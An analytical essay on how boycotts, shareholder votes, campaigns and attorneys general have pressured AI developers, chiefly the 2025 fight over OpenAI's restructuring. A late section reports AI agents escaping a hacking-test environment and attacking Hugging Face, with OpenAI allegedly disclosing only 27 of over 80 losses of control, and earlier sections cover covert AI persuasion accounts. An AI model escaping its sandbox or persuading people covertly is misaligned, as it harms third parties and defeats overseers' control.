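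Newer research on boycotts that spread through social media has looked mostly at sales, and the results vary widely. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied the 2020 boycott of Goya, a food company whose chief executive had praised Donald Trump. Sales rose by about 22 per cent as supporters rushed to buy Goya's products, then returned to normal within three weeks. The same researchers found that Bud Light beer lost more than a quarter of its sales in the three months after a conservative boycott began in 2023. Many of the people the brand had offended were regular customers who could easily switch to another beer.

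### Campaigns against AI companies

QuitGPT, probably the largest consumer campaign against an AI company so far, asks people to cancel ChatGPT, mainly because of political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, and another $25 million to a group that campaigns for looser AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider drive in February 2026 to cancel technology subscriptions, recommended QuitGPT because it considered "narrow and easy" boycotts the most effective. The historian Rutger Bregman has similarly argued for boycotting one vulnerable target. A sceptic in the forum thread *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt* replied that Bregman's only example was the Montgomery bus boycott, and that he gave no evidence that it was an important cause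 of the end of segregation.

The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, after the department had agreed to similar limits. Claude then overtook ChatGPT as the top app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent, while US downloads fell 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday.

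Altman soon admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. The backlash, which the app rankings made visible to reporters, staff and investors within a day, probably contributed to this. But the concession came from the chief executive, and there is no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee had any part in it.

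It is much harder to tell how many people took part. In early March QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million supporters, but according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, this total combined people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared the news. Even that total was less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led campaign that was still gaining attention. By then QuitGPT was citing 700,000 pledges to cancel. The two totals count different things, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the movement had shrunk.

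In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analysed the card payments of 174 million US consumers and found that 2.4 per cent of them, or about 4.2 million people, were paying OpenAI in April 2026. AI companies keep 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers for a year. Even at 45 per cent, OpenAI would lose about 2.3 million of these customers within a year without any boycott. Nearly all of these customers pay $30 a month or less. If all 700,000 pledges came from people paying $30 a month, OpenAI would lose around $250 million a year.

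The same data suggest that AI companies are more vulnerable to boycotts than most companies, because customers see the services as close substitutes and have little loyalty to any one. ChatGPT resembles Bud Light in that respect. Egan and colleagues found that customers switch more when a company releases a major new model, so a boycott might do a company more harm if it coincided with a rival's release.

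Users can also push a company towards less caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A few months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

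The street protests of 2025 were tiny by comparison, and the protesters demanded more. In June several dozen supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise to publish safety tests. In September protesters went on hunger strike outside DeepMind and Anthropic to demand that the companies stop racing to build more powerful AI. Neither company agreed. No board, trust or council at an AI developer is publicly known to have reversed a decision because of a street protest or a consumer boycott. Campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring addressed open letters to a more powerful audience, attorneys general.

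### Tesla's small shareholders and Musk's following

Unlike a protest movement, an online following gathers around one person, who can direct it at any hour with almost no effort. Musk's huge audience on X made little difference in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but many of his followers own shares in Tesla, the carmaker he runs, and can vote as shareholders.

Tesla develops AI for driving and for humanoid robots. In January 2024 Musk posted that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about a quarter of its votes. Two weeks later, in a case brought by a shareholder who had owned nine shares, a Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, cancelled his 2018 pay package, worth about $56 billion. McCormick found that Musk had in effect controlled the negotiations over his own pay, and that Tesla had misled shareholders about the directors' ties to him before the shareholders approved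 the package.

Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve the same pay package for Musk again and to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. The directors were supposed to supervise Musk, but they spent company money on a campaign to win votes for his pay. The company set up a website, bought advertisements and entered shareholders who voted in a draw for factory tours with Musk. Musk also appealed for votes on X, and the night before the June meeting he posted that both proposals were winning by wide margins.

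Musk's pay package won 72 per cent of the votes cast by shareholders other than him and his brother. He had said that roughly 90 per cent of the individual investors who had voted by then supported him. The same package had won 73 per cent in 2018 without a campaign on this scale, so his following may not explain the result.

The campaign may have mattered more for turnout. Individual investors typically vote about 30 per cent of their shares. The move to Texas needed a majority of all shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. In the invented example below, institutions own 60 of every 100 shares, vote 50 of them and split evenly. Individuals own the other 40, and nine in ten of those who vote support the leader.

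| Individuals' turnout | Votes for | Votes against | Support among votes cast | Support among all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.8 | 26.2 | 58% | 35.8% |
| 70% | 50.2 | 27.8 | 64% | 50.2% |

Higher turnout raises the leader's share of the votes cast by only six points, but it turns a clear defeat into a narrow win if the rules require a majority of all shares. Holders of about 63 per cent of all Tesla shares voted for the company's move to Texas. Holders of roughly 72 per cent voted for or against the pay package.

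In December 2024 McCormick let her judgment stand despite the second vote. She ruled that a company can't overturn a trial result by holding a vote afterwards, and that Tesla's documents had again misled shareholders.

In 2025, Tesla's board proposed a new pay package for Elon Musk, worth up to $1 trillion if the company met very ambitious targets. Musk told investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then lose control of it. The two main proxy advisers recommended voting no, as they had in 2024. Tesla shareholders on X tried to influence how funds run by the broker Charles Schwab voted the Tesla shares they held, threatening to move their accounts elsewhere if the funds followed that advice. Schwab then announced that its funds would vote yes, but said it had decided after its own careful review.

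The new package passed in November 2025 with more than 75 per cent of the vote. This time Musk could vote his own stake of about 15 per cent. With turnout at roughly 74 per cent, support among the other shareholders who voted was probably a little under 70 per cent.

The same shareholders gave less support to a proposal that Tesla invest in xAI, Musk's separate AI company. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions, which count as votes against under Tesla's rules. Tesla still agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

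Delaware's supreme court restored the 2018 package in December 2025. The court did not rely on the 2024 vote. It held that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because that left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The move to Texas may have a longer-lasting effect. A new Texas law allowed Tesla to adopt a rule in May 2025 that only holders of at least 3 per cent of its shares can sue directors on the company's behalf. A stake of that size was worth about $30 billion, so the owner of nine shares could no longer bring such a case.

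### Fake and machine-written support

A body that counts emails or public comments has no guarantee that each one comes from a real person, whereas each vote at Tesla belonged to a real share. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

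New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, many using real people's names without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old student had used software to submit more than 7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined some 800,000 comments that were not copies of a standard letter and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal, a much higher share than among all the comments. The commission repealed the rule anyway and said that it had weighed the arguments, not the number of comments. US law requires this, but the fake comments made it much easier to dismiss the real opposition.

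To gauge support for a campaign, an overseer could contact a random sample of the people who apparently wrote to it. If 400 of them reply, the share who confirm that they sent a message will usually be within about five percentage points of the true share. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, but even a rough check would have exposed the problem in 2017.

Many of the 2017 fakes repeated the same sentences, which made them easier to find. Language models can write each message differently. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored their arguments to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The forum's volunteer moderators learned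 of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. A small trust or council is therefore unlikely to spot similar messages in its inbox.

### Persuading people and mobilising them

AI can also persuade real people to support a campaign. Contacting a sample of signatories would not reveal this, because they would confirm that they had signed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to UK adults for about seven minutes about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with people who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

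How much a model changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it collected, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style. Factual information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signatures, but by less than any of the other seven strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

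Pressure campaigns depend mainly on that second group. If a campaign can get enough people who already think a board is wrong to write, cancel or vote, it doesn't need to convince the rest of the public. If all 50,000 sympathisers on a campaign's list agreed to a seven-minute chat, an effect of 19.7 points would bring in nearly 10,000 extra signatures. If only one in fifty agreed, it would bring in about 200. Participants in the experiments were paid to talk to the AI, so for a real campaign, getting people's attention would probably be the hard part. Signing a petition is also far easier than resigning from a job or moving a brokerage account.

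Individual persuasion matters more when a campaign tries to win over the members of an oversight body. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, AI moved people's views on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared for hours. In another, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

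AI's advantage came largely from volume. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is a problem for overseers, who may receive long, confident submissions from a developer or its critics and have little time to check them.

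But people first have to agree to argue with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, and Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026) also expects influence to be harder in the real world than in studies.

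Members of a board or council are more exposed to this than the general public, because reading arguments is part of their job. But they may also know the subject better, and in the debating experiments AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. AI's effect on opinions also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Members who vote on the day they hear a persuasive case are therefore likely to be swayed much more than members who must wait and reconsider it.

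## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI made plans to end its nonprofit's control over the company. Former employees, academics and charities spent most of the following year trying to prevent this. They had no votes at OpenAI and little business to withhold from it, so they appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the plan. These campaigners wanted to preserve the authority of OpenAI's nonprofit board, whereas staff and investors had used pressure to overrule it in 2023.

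### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control.

Investors grew uneasy with this arrangement after the board dismissed Altman. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for work in fields such as health care and education. The change became more urgent in early 2025 because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

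A charity's directors can't simply give away its assets or powers, because they hold them for a public purpose. Members of the public usually have no right to sue over this, so the state does it for them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity", according to her office's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her counterpart in California, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets there, even if their legal home is in another state.

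Jennings and Bonta could each have gone to court. OpenAI might have won, but a case that ran past December could have cost it $20 billion of funding, so the possibility of a legal challenge gave both officials a strong bargaining position.

### From the first letters to the change of plan

The campaign began in January 2024, before the plan was public, when the consumer group Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024). The group asked again later that year in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, citing evidence from a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Jennings opened her own review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring came out.

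Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, also tried to buy it. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously refused within days, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes the offer as a likely attempt to raise the price OpenAI would have to pay its own nonprofit. The offer was more than three times the $30 billion stake then reportedly under discussion for the nonprofit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Musk would also have bought control, which Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had valued at $30 billion or more (The Markup, 2025).

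On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of letting private investors profit from charitable assets. Within a week, however, his office disclosed that it would not join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because it did not see how the case served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

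Later that month a second group, Not For Private Gain, published *An Open Letter* (2025). Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefited humanity, not to build AGI. They said no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of the company, since even a very rich charity could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. They asked the attorneys general to block the plan and to check whether the nonprofit's directors were willing to stand up to management. If the directors weren't, the officials could remove them and appoint an independent oversight body.

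On 5 May, less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The same announcement ended the caps on investors' profits, under which everything above a set limit would have gone to the nonprofit. The campaigners were not satisfied and wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. Three days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions".

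### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In the months before the final agreement, OpenAI used its court case against Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding their records. They included the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organise the April petition; Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation; and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

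OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding or coordinating the criticism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and said it was fair to ask who was behind this. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking Musk's money.

The groups objected most to how much information OpenAI asked for. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home at dinner time, and that it covered his private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety law. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the company wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

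A defendant may have good reason to check whether a competitor is paying for a campaign against it. But a broad demand for records is much harder on a small group than on a large company. A hypothetical $50,000 legal bill for answering one would take a tenth of a group's $500,000 annual budget. Calvin and Johnston responded by criticising OpenAI even more publicly. Other groups may have kept quiet, which would leave no record.

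### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and a safety committee that can halt a release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Jennings's announcement contain several further conditions:

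- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and any new shares that carry votes for directors.
- The company must give the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the foundation's board decides.
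- OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or of mission, and he can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense.
- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and foundation directors twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, though its own board judges who qualifies.

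Bonta also negotiated for the state's economy. The memorandum opens with several clauses about the jobs and taxes OpenAI brings to California, and in the first condition OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters there.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with both the old structure and the plan the campaigners had opposed. The table below summarises the main points.

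| Question | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the company | Nothing | Safety decisions and the appointment of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Will OpenAI stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it? | Yes | No such promise | Yes, as a published principle |
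| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. They most regretted that the nonprofit would lose its authority over AGI. They also worried that the right to extra shares, which depends on the company growing tenfold within 15 years, would encourage the foundation to favour speed over caution.

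The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, up from the $30 billion reported in January, but much of this increase came from OpenAI's rising value. The $30 billion was between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October valuation of $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion. The larger share therefore added between $34 billion and $86 billion. In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps, and OpenAI has not published enough to show what that right was worth.

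Only the foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, but investors also have some influence over them. The campaigners found that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board within a year. The foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. That would require the support of Microsoft, whose stake was 27 per cent according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Microsoft benefited from the restructuring in other ways, including OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

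### The verdict against Musk

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the attorneys general's agreement a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to keep fighting the restructuring in court. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and in May the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Musk lost because he sued after the legal deadline, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether the nonprofit received a fair price, or whether the conditions of October 2025 were strict enough. No appeal court had ruled on the verdict by early December 2026.

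In 2025 Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The trial later produced some evidence about how the nonprofit was using its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee stepped in.

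### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The new structure faced a much harder test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

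OpenAI's directors must put the mission first when they decide how to test and monitor such models. Not For Private Gain therefore asked whether the safety committee had known about earlier escapes. It found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had its own staff. At that point the foundation had also not yet appointed Paul Christiano. He joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for a second director from outside the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* pointed out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still also sat on the company's board.

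California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

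OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, rather than on the conditions he obtained in 2025. The memorandum doesn't appear in the complaint's introduction, although he could have taken a dispute about it to the same San Francisco court.

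Bonta probably had practical reasons for this choice. To prove a breach of the memorandum's most important condition, he would have to show that directors considered shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision, and he would need their private records. It is easier to compare a company's public promises with its conduct. The memorandum also sets no fines, whereas the Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two defendants would come to a trivial $400,000, but the total could be serious if it counted each misled customer. Bonta is also asking the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

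Bonta could have brought the same claims without the campaign. That month Public Citizen and three other groups used the same law to sue five AI companies, including Google and Meta, which have no such agreement with the state. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case.

The campaign affected who is being sued. Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no responsibility for how the company tests its models. Bonta has named both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise it, as defendants over the same failures.

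### How much the campaign caused

Jennings and Bonta might have won the same conditions without any campaign. Jennings opened her review six months before the April letters and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. By her account, she focused on safety, nonprofit control and a fair price from the start. In her announcement, she attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta, and does not mention the campaigners.

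The California and Delaware attorneys general had other reasons to worry about OpenAI. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots, which they called "unacceptable", according to Beecher Local's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* (2025). In January 2025 even Weissman, one of the leading campaigners, had described Bonta's office as "a serious regulator of nonprofits".

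But Jennings had an obvious interest in taking credit for the result, and in California the dates fit the campaigners' story fairly well. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it began around April 2024, a few months after Public Citizen first asked for one. Taylor gave civic leaders part of the credit for the change of plan. His statement is also weak evidence, because OpenAI looked better if it had listened to the public than if two officials had forced it to change.

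An older case suggests that officials may ask for little when nobody presses them. In the early 1990s, the nonprofit health insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit company, and state regulators at first asked for very little in return. Objections from consumer groups and legislators greatly increased the amount, and about $3 billion went to two new health foundations. That dispute was mostly about money, whereas OpenAI's critics argued that money was not enough.

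The campaign probably had more effect on what the attorneys general demanded than on whether they intervened. They could hardly have ignored a charity giving up control of one of the world's most valuable start-ups. It is less certain that, without the campaign, they would have insisted on a rule that puts the mission before profit in safety decisions. OpenAI's announcement in May 2025 had no such rule, and the October agreement addressed many of the concerns in the campaigners' letter of 12 May. But the officials' own lawyers could have found the same gaps, and because the negotiations were private, outsiders can't trace any particular condition to a letter.

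Jennings and Bonta also turned down much of what the campaigners wanted. They let the restructuring go ahead, left the directors in place and accepted the end of the profit caps. The campaigners had few ways to penalize either official for refusing, since few voters choose an attorney general based on charity law. They had to rely mainly on legal arguments, while OpenAI could offer California jobs and tax revenue. In May 2026 a coalition of critics asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

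## Political pressure on government AI institutes

The two attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI are elected, so no superior can dismiss them over a case. Officials who test AI models for governments are much easier to overrule. Ministers and political appointees can replace them, cut their budgets or stop their reports, often without giving a reason. In 2026 the American institute lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish, although no public campaign is known to have asked for either.

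### The weak legal basis of the US institute

President Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. Its staff test, with developers' consent, whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

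The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. In early 2025 it narrowly escaped major cuts and was absent from an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The new name planned in late May still included "safety", but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". After that order, the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

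The official tasks of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conflict. Its small staff must look for dangers in American models and also defend their makers' interests abroad. NIST describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government and expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

Congress has never formally authorised the institute, as FedScoop notes, so an administration can rename or reorganise it without a vote. It also has very little money. Congress provided up to $10 million to set it up in 2024 and up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Its 2026 total is about $15 million if half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund is included, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

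In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorised sum is only a ceiling, because Congress decides separately each year how much to spend.

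A law would make the institute harder to abolish, but it might do little to protect the director from dismissal. Under a broader draft bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Whoever appoints an official can usually dismiss that official unless a law provides otherwise, and court rulings on dismissing officials may limit the protections Congress can add.

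### The staff who opposed Paul Christiano

The first known attempt to influence who worked at the institute came from inside NIST. In March 2024, staff and scientists there threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. They feared that the institute's objectivity would be compromised by his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing AI catastrophes. One source also complained that managers had rushed Christiano through hiring.

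This account comes from VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which relies on at least two anonymous sources and does not give the number of people ready to leave. The article also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden had assigned to the institute. But Kaushik thought the Commerce Secretary should reconsider the appointment if it would drive out NIST's best scientists.

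The threat failed, and on 16 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety. Phib (2024) reposted the announcement in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No mass resignation became public, and Christiano still held the post in mid-2026, under a different president.

OpenAI's board had given in to a similar threat from its staff a few months earlier, but the objectors at NIST had no public letter and no known job offers elsewhere. Raimondo had reportedly chosen Christiano personally, and she could run the rest of her department without the objectors.

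### Collin Burns's four days as director

Two years later, an objection to another researcher's past succeeded. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the institute's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was no longer in the post by that Thursday.

*White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that anonymous sources told the Washington Post the White House had forced Burns out because officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic. The administration had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute with the company over military use of Claude. MeriTalk, which also summarises the Post's reporting, adds that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked.

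The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). While Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

The two accounts are compatible. The department said whom it had chosen but not why it had changed its mind so quickly, and the Post's sources gave a reason. Readers can't check who those sources were, but the timing supports their account, because departments rarely find a better candidate in the same week they hire a director.

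Burns's past was a legitimate concern because he would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his recent employer. But governments usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about that company. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, yet the reported concern was only about Anthropic. If the Post's sources are right, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic determined who could lead the body that tests all developers' models.

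### What the institute stopped publishing

In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the institute's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the US institute was already doing.

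A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public model reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and links the instruction to fears that criminals or terrorists could misuse new models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

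The institute continued to publish some assessments during the pause. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after finishing it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the assessment's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

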